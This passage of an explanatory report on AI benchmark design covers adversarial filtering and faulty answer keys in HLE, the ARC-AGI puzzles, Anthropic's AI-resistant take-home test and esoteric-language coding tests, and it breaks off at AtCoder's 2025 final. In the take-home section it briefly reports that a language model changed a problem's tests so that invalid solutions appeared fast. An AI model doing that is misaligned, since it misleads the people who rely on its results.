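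NVIDIA accepted a weaker model to get more attempts. Storing the model's numbers with less precision, along with other changes for speed, lowered its average result for a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points, but let each processor produce text 3.7 times as fast. The score of 535.4 therefore reflects a complete system with up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors, not how well the model would do with one attempt at each problem. The team describes the comparison as one under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

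The IOI did not supervise this unofficial run, so outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's account of the conditions. It was also a single run. Afterwards, the team ran the standard five-round procedure five more times on the same problems and averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. At least one of those runs would have finished behind Xu. The live score falls within this range, so the larger final round may have helped only a little, if at all.

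The result is very unlikely to come from memorized solutions, because the model was complete before the contest and the problems were not public. Scores on the 2025 problems are harder to interpret. NVIDIA had removed those problems from its own training data, but models from 2026 could still have been trained on solutions to them. However, the system did no worse on the 2026 problems than the earlier version had done on the 2025 ones, even though the lower gold threshold suggests that people found the 2026 contest harder.

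New problems made this score trustworthy, but they did not make the contest hard for the system, which missed only 64.6 of the 600 points. The IOI's setters choose six problems to separate several hundred students, and keeping those problems secret until the contest doesn't make them harder. A 2027 contest of similar difficulty would leave few points for distinguishing stronger systems, especially if repeated runs of the same system still differed by 50 points.

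## Selecting problems that models fail

New problems rule out memorized answers, but they can still be too easy to separate strong systems, as NVIDIA's olympiad result showed. A setter who wants a harder test can give candidate problems to current models and keep only the ones they get wrong, which researchers call adversarial filtering. The resulting test is hard for those models, at least for a while, but this method also favors problems with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing.

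Most studies of the method use questions about language or general knowledge, but the same thing can happen with code when a faulty hidden test rejects a correct program.

### How AFLite finds the easy items

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a filtering algorithm designed to remove items that a program can get right through a shortcut. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested it on more datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). One of these datasets, SNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the test-taker decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences unintentionally left clues in them. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, chose the right answer 72% of the time when it saw only the second sentence.

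AFLite works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small random sample of the items, then set the sample aside. Use the model to compute an embedding for each remaining item.
2. Split the remaining items at random. Train a simple classifier on the embeddings and answers in one part, and have it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the total number of predictions for it.
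4. Discard the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a chosen threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

For example, if the classifiers predicted an item 40 times and were right 38 times, its score is 0.95 and it would probably be removed in the first round. The repetition matters because the classifiers have to learn again from the harder items that remain. Le Bras and colleagues also tried removing the same number of items in a single pass with one model. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the items left after that pass, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

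The table gives accuracy on SNLI. In the middle column, the models had trained on a random subset as small as the filtered one.

| Test-taker | Original | Random subset | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT, an older model | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. The filter also made the shortcut through the second sentence much less useful, as intended. But people's scores also fell by ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed items that were easy for legitimate reasons. It may also have kept a larger share of items whose official answer is doubtful.

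### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used a simpler filter. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields from specialists around the world. Leading models tried each proposed question before any reviewer saw it, and any question they could answer was rejected. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these went on to human review (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

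The reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. This is understandable with 13,000 specialist questions, but it meant that the main evidence that many of the questions were good was that models failed them.

GPT-4o and o1 scored below 10% when the benchmark came out. These scores are a poor measure of how the models would do on expert questions in general, because the filter had removed most of the questions they could answer.

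### The arithmetic of faulty items

Some invented numbers show how quickly errors build up. Suppose a setter collects 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys, and a model never happens to match a wrong key. If the model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, it leaves 190 sound and 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the filtered test is faulty. If it solves 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of them remain, and about half the test is faulty. In general, when a share e of the original questions is faulty and the model solves a share s of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

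e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

At 99% solved, this comes to 84%. The setter has made no more mistakes than before, but the model has removed nearly everything else.

Careful review can bring the error rate back down. For the test filtered at 95%, reviewers would have to catch all but two or three of the 50 wrong keys to return to the original rate of 5%. This gets harder as models improve, because the sound questions left after filtering are also the ones that take an expert longest to check.

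The same selection effect occurs when someone examines a model's failures on an existing benchmark. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently.

### What the audits of HLE found

Scale AI expected some errors and paid people to report them. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion*, this bounty ended on 21 March 2025. Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading. It used human reviewers and the kind of AI agent it builds, and released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

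Phan and colleagues responded with a targeted review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They estimated the disagreement rate for the whole benchmark at 15.4%. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

The 18% and 29% figures don't necessarily conflict, because an expert may accept an answer that a published paper contradicts, and FutureHouse also counted answers that were only misleading. If the disputed answers were all wrong, somebody who answered every question correctly would score at most about 85%, even by the lowest of the three figures.

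A small initial error rate could have produced all of the faulty questions. About 19% of the attempts got past the models. If the later review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, wrong answer keys in 3% to 5% of the attempts would be enough to make 18% to 29% of the surviving questions faulty. This estimate is rough because several attempts may have been versions of one question.

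The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba. Outside experts checked all 2,500 questions, with eight model-generated solutions to each for comparison. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts then independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were unresolved, often because a question depended on an unstated convention or needed expertise the team lacked.

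More than 27% of HLE was usable, because many revisions changed only an answer's accompanying explanation, which isn't scored. The next table shows how much the corrections affected six models' results on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
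|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that the changed questions made up about 26% of the total. The figures for most other models imply the same share. The 26% figure is close to FutureHouse's 29%, but it covers all subjects and leaves out any errors among the unresolved questions.

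The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, compared with 52.5% on the corrected ones, and that Grok scored about 24% and 43%. So the faulty questions were not especially difficult. Many probably entered the benchmark only because a wrong answer key marked the models' correct answers as failures in 2024.

Caution is needed because the unchanged group includes the unresolved questions, and any errors in those would lower its scores. Models also helped check answers and suggest repairs, which could have pulled the corrected answers toward the answers models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' proposals.

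Some of these judgments are debatable. One corrected question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often drafted words should be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might prefer the original.

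The corrections kept the six models in the same order but narrowed the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 from 5.6 points to 3.5, so anyone who relied on the size of the original gap would have been misled.

### Fairness to the models in the filter

Selecting problems that one model fails can distort a ranking even if every answer key is correct. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 sound problems, and there are 100 that neither solves. If the setter keeps only the 200 problems that A failed, A scores zero and B solves half. Selecting the problems that B failed would reverse the scores.

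Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets. They used each model to filter the test items with AFLite, then scored all 18 on the remaining items. On a dataset much like SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

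The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model ranked several places lower when the filter used the same underlying model as its own, and none ranked higher. Some of the change was probably noise, since the scores were packed between 35% and 45%, where a few items can change the order, but noise alone would have moved some models up as well.

For two of the datasets, Phang and colleagues also had five people's judgments on each item. The stronger the filtering model, the less these people agreed about the items that survived. This is consistent with filtering raising the share of items with wrong answer keys, though the researchers could not tell whether the items were mislabeled, ambiguous or simply hard. They suggest filtering with several different models, which would spread the disadvantage more evenly among models but would still favor items people disagree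 about.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that finding items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A developer can move up the ranking by building a model that makes different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Filtering also removes tasks that test skills the filtering model has already mastered. If that model never fails at reading dates from a text file, the benchmark will include no such tasks, and a later model that is bad at them will not score lower for it. Bowman and Dahl prefer larger or harder tests that cover the full range of the task and have carefully checked answers.

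Their alternative needs many more items to compare strong models. They estimate that distinguishing a score of 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as distinguishing 80% from 81%. This is a good reason to want harder items, and it is why setters keep returning to filters despite the objections.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give the main defense of adversarial tests in *Dynabench*. Dynabench is a web platform where people try to write items that a model will get wrong but another person will get right. Writers see the model's answer immediately. Other people then check each item that fooled the model, which should remove items that the writer answered wrongly.

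Kiela and colleagues note that models had beaten the human scores on several standard tests while still failing simple examples that people made up. They consider worst-case performance more informative than average performance for a system in a critical setting. Collecting new rounds of examples against newer models also keeps the test from saturating. A predecessor, *Adversarial NLI* (2019), had collected three rounds of sentence pairs in this way. Models that scored above 90% on the ordinary versions of the task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. The people writing the pairs also found it harder to fool the models, succeeding in fewer than one in ten attempts in the later rounds.

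That success rate is itself a useful way to compare models. If people need ten tries to fool one model and thirty to fool another, the second is probably more reliable, and neither has been tested on items chosen because the other failed them. Bowman and Dahl also think such competitions could be used alongside ordinary benchmarks. A fixed set of the collected items is still biased against the model used to collect it. Phang and colleagues found that the model used to collect the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* scored clearly below chance on them, while the largest newer models did better.

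### Puzzles that people can solve

Dynabench has a second person check items, so that the filter selects those that models fail and people get right. The idea is older than language models. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, small tests such as reading distorted letters, to keep automated programs out. But in 2014 Google reported that its software could read its hardest distorted text with more than 99% accuracy.

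Winograd schemas were a similar attempt for language. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. The idea was that a program would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% right, and *WinoGrande* used AFLite to build a larger and harder collection.

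The most persistent attempt of this kind is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". People solve the puzzles without programming, but programmers have written many systems to solve them, and developers report the scores next to those from coding benchmarks.

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape. The solver works out the rule from these examples and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no text, and the rules rely only on notions that nearly everybody has, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

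ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By the end of 2024, the best competition result was 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% outside the competition, using a very large amount of computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, lists weaknesses that had become apparent by then. Most puzzles took only one or two steps of reasoning, the same kinds of rule recurred, and a program could find many answers by brute force.

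ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines more rules in each puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested its puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training. Most sessions took place at one venue in San Diego (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, so every puzzle is solvable, though no one person could necessarily solve them all. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as for ARC-AGI-1.

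### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that teaches the basic moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve most games in a few minutes, and the designers aimed to keep every game under about 20 minutes.

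The designers tried to prevent luck or familiarity from helping. A program pressing random keys for up to a million steps had to fail every level after the first. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The human testing was larger than before. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the median number of actions among those who finished a level became its human baseline. An agent that needs more actions than the baseline gets this share of the credit for the level:

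(human actions / agent's actions)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, because the ratio of actions is squared. Trial and error therefore lowers the score sharply, but thinking does not, so an agent may compute for as long as it likes before each move.

The following table compares early and later scores for the three versions.

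| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | "Almost saturated" by spring 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The description of ARC-AGI-2 comes from ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, which also reports that two new models in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. The first version remained difficult for models for five years, the second for about one, and the third for less than that.

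The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different software around the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. At the low reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with the other version. The model could evidently work out the games, but having to reconstruct its own thinking from notes held it back under the standard conditions.

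With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a model had learned how a game worked, it usually needed about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to win. Computing cost would still separate them, since the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

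### Chollet's argument and the charge of oddity

Chollet argues for such puzzles by distinguishing skill from intelligence. A high score on a familiar task shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a test of intelligence has to use tasks that nobody could have practiced. If ordinary people can do such a task without instruction, it needs no specialist knowledge, so a model that fails must lack something more general.

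The history of ARC-AGI-1 gives this some support. Between 2019 and 2024, language models grew much larger and improved on most tests, but they still did poorly on these puzzles. Scores rose sharply only with models that reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to identify this change precisely. The foundation is judging its own test, but the benchmark was informative because it separated the new kind of model from the old.

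Requiring that people can solve each puzzle also solves part of the problem with HLE, because an official answer that several people reach independently is very unlikely to be wrong. This requirement is much easier to meet with colored grids than with questions that only a handful of specialists understand.

Selecting puzzles that people solve and models fail does not ensure that the puzzles matter. People find countless tasks easy, and a setter who looks for the ones that models fail may end up testing quirks of current models. Bowman and Dahl point out that anyone could build an unreasonable test for any imperfect model by including only examples it gets wrong. Requiring that people succeed narrows the choice, but plenty of odd tasks would still qualify.

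*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend more on perception than on planning. A person sees colored shapes, while a model may receive thousands of numbers and have to work out which ones form an object. The effect of preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also suggests that part of the difficulty came from the setup in which the model played. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that finishing a game in as few actions as a person is useful evidence about a model's behavior but should not define good reasoning.

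Training on similar puzzles has also undermined the claim that ARC puzzles are new to models. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened to the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colors that ARC-AGI assigns to its numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colors. The new version's private games therefore have to be different in kind from the public ones as well as secret.

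Chollet's argument is a convincing reason to take a low score seriously, because the models really couldn't do something that people find easy. But it doesn't establish how much the missing ability matters for other work. In the spring of 2026 the best public models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and in July an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at AtCoder. The ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been little help to anyone choosing a model to write programs. ARC Prize is also careful about high scores and does not regard GPT-6 Astra's as proof of general intelligence.

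Programming contest results show which problems at least one person solved. By 2026, the difficulty was finding solved problems that models failed. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the AtCoder algorithm final, so selecting only those that a finalist had solved and the system had failed would have left none.

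## Redesigning tests for people to stay ahead of models

Some employers and contest organizers ban people from submitting a model's work. Others allow AI and try to write problems on which a good candidate still does better than the model alone.

### The floor under the scores

When candidates may use a model, nobody has to score below it. Each candidate can attempt the problem, run the model as well, and submit the better answer:

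submitted score = max(own score, model's score)

The table applies this to five candidates who would score between 30 and 90 without help.

| Own score | With a model at 50 | With a model at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 45 | 50 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 75 | 75 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |

With a model that scores 50, only the two weakest candidates tie, and an employer with two vacancies would still hire the same people. With one that scores 80, four of the five tie and the employer can identify only the best. The average also rises from 60 to 82, so the applicants look much better than they are.

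The formula assumes that candidates can tell which answer is better, which is easy when a program reports the score. It leaves out people who do better with a model than either would alone, a skill some employers would want to find. It also treats the model's score as fixed, but two candidates who leave everything to the model will get slightly different results, and an employer could mistake that luck for ability.

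### Anthropic's take-home test

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume describes how this happened to a hiring test at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In late 2023 the company had too few performance engineers, who make programs run as fast as the hardware allows. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, got more promising candidates than the company could interview, and spent two weeks designing a four-hour take-home test.

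He wrote a simulator for an imaginary accelerator, a chip that performs many similar calculations at once. Each candidate received a correct but slow program for this chip, which moved a batch of inputs through a tree one step at a time. The task was to rewrite it so that it took fewer clock cycles. The chip offered several ways to do this:

- **Wide instructions:** the chip has several units, for example for arithmetic and for reading memory, and one instruction can give each of them something to do in the same cycle.
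- **Vector operations:** one instruction can apply the same calculation to many numbers.
- **Several cores:** different parts of the chip can work on different inputs.
- **Scratchpad memory:** the programmer decides what to keep in a small, fast memory, which an ordinary processor would manage by itself.

As a simplified example, suppose the program has to load, change and store each of 256 numbers, and each step takes one cycle. Doing everything in sequence takes 768 cycles. With wide instructions, the chip can store the first number while it changes the second and loads the third, so the job takes 258 cycles. If each instruction can also handle eight numbers at once, it takes 34. The real task is harder because the steps depend on one another and compete for the same units.

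Hume wanted a test that offered many possible improvements, so that no single insight would decide the result, and more work than even strong candidates could finish. Candidates needed no knowledge of deep learning. They worked in their own editors with nobody watching, and had time to read the code and build tools, which a 50-minute interview rarely allows. They could also use AI, as they would on the job. Hume expected a longer problem to be hard for a model to complete alone.

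About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. The highest scorer from the first group soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their résumés. These are good signs, but Hume gives no figures for how well scores predicted job performance. Anthropic presumably hired few of the people who did badly, so it couldn't check whether the test had wrongly rejected any of them.

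### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost any candidate had in four hours. The test could still identify the very best applicants, as in the last column of the table above.

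Nobody had exhausted the problem in four hours, so he used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, and started a second version there. He added features to the chip and removed the extra cores, which Claude had already learned to use. He also cut the time to two hours, because finding four free hours had delayed some applications by weeks. The second version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

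The redesigned test worked for several months. Then an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour and stopped, concluding that memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reached the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick that avoids the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human result for that time, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4. Anthropic's internal software for running models on long tasks later produced better results without such a hint.

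Anthropic has since released the original problem with the second version's instruction set. The slow program takes 147,734 cycles, according to trirpi, an engineer who analyzed it. Hume published the results for models up to Opus 4.5, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists some newer results alongside its public leaderboard.

| Model | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's software | 2,164 |
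| GLM 5.2 | One 3-hour run | 1,990 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in Anthropic's software | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in Anthropic's software | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours of repeated attempts | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in improved software | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run | 999 |

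The best human result in two hours was about 1,790 cycles. Given twice as long, Fable 5 wrote a program that took 44% fewer cycles. Hume wrote in January 2026 that the fastest human solution, with no time limit, was well ahead of anything Claude had produced. That lead has probably shrunk a lot since then. *Anthropic's Compiler Challenge*, an engineer's analysis of the released problem, discusses solutions of about 1,000 cycles, close to Fable 5's result.

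According to the same analysis, nearly every cycle at that level has to use the chip's units in the same proportions, so the programmer has to choose and schedule the instructions together. Winning then depends on finding the best combination among an enormous number of possibilities, a search that suits a machine that can try many programs quickly.

Paradigm describes the newer scores as single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. The newer models also came out after Anthropic published the problem and engineers began to discuss solutions online, so these models may have learned some of the tricks in training.

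Every submission below 1,300 cycles on the first day of the problem's release was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the task easier, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Paradigm now runs a contestant's Python code only to generate the chip's instructions, then simulates those instructions with its own software. It does this for nine random inputs and counts the worst result, so a program that happens to be fast on one input has no advantage.

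### Two rejected options and a failed problem

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He worried about enforcement, but he also thought that people who still contributed so much at work should be able to distinguish themselves in a test that allowed the same tools. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude could alone. But people usually spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Claude worked so fast that anyone trying to direct it would always be catching up with what it had already done. A candidate's best strategy might be to let it work and watch.

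That second option would also have measured a narrow range of ability. If Claude alone scores 80 and the pass mark is 85, a candidate who could reach 75 unaided gets the same result as one who could reach 30. An employer who wants only exceptional people could accept this, but most employers also need to choose among applicants below that level.

Hume based his first replacement test on one of the hardest optimizations he had done at Anthropic. The program had to transpose a table of data, swapping its rows and columns, without causing bank conflicts. A chip's memory is divided into banks, and a conflict occurs when several requests go to the same bank and have to wait for one another. Claude helped him build the test in less than a day.

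Claude Opus 4.5 avoided transposing the data by reorganizing the whole calculation. Hume hadn't thought of this, and it wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. Claude fell short of the best solution to the new version until he gave it a larger thinking budget. Hume had worked out his own solution from first principles, but engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with bank conflicts, so Claude's training data probably contained plenty of useful examples.

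### Puzzles with tiny instruction sets

For his next attempt, Hume looked for something that few engineers had written about. He took the idea from programming games by the studio Zachtronics. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, the player divides a program among several chips, each with room for about ten instructions and one or two stored values.

Such limits force people to program in unusual ways. Suppose a chip must alternate between two signals but has no free memory to record which it sent last. The programmer can write the two steps one after the other, so that the chip's position in the program determines which signal comes next. Programmers seldom need this trick on ordinary computers, which have plenty of memory for one more variable.

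The new test consists of several puzzles that candidates solve on an invented machine, using as few instructions as possible. Hume wrote more puzzles after Opus 4.5 failed a medium-hard one. He then asked colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did to check that people could still beat Claude. This check helps rule out puzzles that are too difficult for people, although his colleagues may well be better at them than most applicants.

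He deliberately left out the visual tools that the games provide. The supplied code only checks whether a solution is valid, so candidates have to decide how much time to spend on debugging tools. They can print values from their program or ask a model to build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. A model can therefore help without solving the puzzle, and the test also measures how candidates choose when to use one.

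Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work well, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any applicant. He also thinks chance may affect results less than before because the puzzles are more independent of one another. If luck affects each of nine equally weighted puzzles separately, the random error in the average is a third of the error on one puzzle. He doesn't report how many candidates these early results cover or how strong the match was.

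The puzzles are less realistic than the original test, which resembled the work of Anthropic's engineers and had enough depth for candidates to take it in different directions. The puzzles simulate unfamiliar work, but an engineer may never have to fit a program into ten instructions. Hume says the team's work now consists largely of difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. He found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared knowledge of the systems involved.

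Hume wondered how long the puzzles would last. His article gives no results for models newer than Opus 4.5, and outsiders can't test newer models on the puzzles because Anthropic keeps them private. The public therefore doesn't know whether the test still works. Fable 5's result on the older problem is one reason to doubt it, and results from benchmarks that use deliberately strange programming languages are another.

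### Esoteric languages and what tools change

People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes or experiments, with little practical use in mind. Few people program in them, so models have few examples to learn from. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells using eight one-character commands, such as one that adds 1 to the current cell. Befunge-98 arranges the program on a grid and lets it run in different directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

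*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 problems in these four languages and a fifth, Unlambda. The problems range from adding two numbers to classic exercises such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. GitHub has 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The researchers argue that developers would have no commercial reason to train models on languages nobody uses.

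The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2% with any of five prompting methods, even though all five supplied documentation for the language. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Some methods let the model see the result of running its program and revise it up to five times, but this helped only a little.

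Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave models the tools of a normal coding agent. The agents could edit files and run their programs without limit. They worked through all 80 problems in one session, with three submissions for each. The team left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The table shows how much this setup changed the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

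| Language | Best result from prompting | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated the required code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. The generator let it name memory cells and reuse working pieces, while Python handled the details.

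When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 79 when it could use Python. It had solved only five with prompting alone, so being able to run and revise programs probably helped too. GPT-5.4 did about as well with generators in other languages, solving 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

With tools, the strongest agents could handle the unfamiliar languages, but weaker agents still struggled. Six agents scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, while their averages on the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. The test therefore separated agents that scored similarly on a more familiar benchmark, although it can't measure improvement beyond GPT-5.4.

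Sharma and colleagues also tried to help the weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems by itself and still solved 12 after written advice to use a generator. With a library of ready-made code for building generators, but no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. A test in a strange language can therefore become much easier for some models when somebody publishes good tools, even if no answers leak.

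Hume's puzzles have some protection against this because they reward short programs. A generator that turns a simple idea into 24,500 bytes would score terribly. But if the programs are very short, a model can write code that tries them all. With 16 possible instructions, there are only about 17 million six-instruction programs. There are about 280 trillion twelve-instruction programs, so a designer can make this search impractical by setting puzzles that need longer programs, though a cleverer search might still succeed.

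### Code golf

Code golf also rewards short programs, but usually in ordinary languages. Padwal tested nine models from the spring of 2025 in Python and C++ on 115 problems from a code golf site. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about the 71st percentile among people who had submitted solutions. Entries on the site are private unless their authors publish them, so models have fewer good examples to copy than for most contest problems.

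Gemini looks stronger by percentile than by success rate. The percentile uses the best of several attempts, while a single attempt produced a working program for only 25% of the C++ problems and 38% of the Python ones. Padwal's rules give a failed problem a percentile of zero, but no model solved more than two-thirds of the C++ problems within eight attempts, so Gemini's average of 74 in C++ probably leaves out many of its failures.

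An advantage of comparing models with people on a live site is that the human standard can rise as players find shorter programs. But the floor described earlier can also affect this standard. If players start submitting programs written by models, a later model's percentile will partly reflect how it compares with older models.

These tests predate the current models, so they are weak evidence of how hard code golf is for models now. Shortening a program also gives quick, exact feedback, because the site reports whether the program works and anyone can count its characters. An agent that can make hundreds of attempts is well suited to this, and the same ability has decided several optimization contests.

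### AtCoder's 2025 final and Sakana's win

About a dozen of the world's best contestants compete in Tokyo in the final of AtCoder's heuristic contest. In July 2025 the finalists had ten hours for a single problem, *Group Commands and Wall Planning* (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model that worked for all ten hours without human help.

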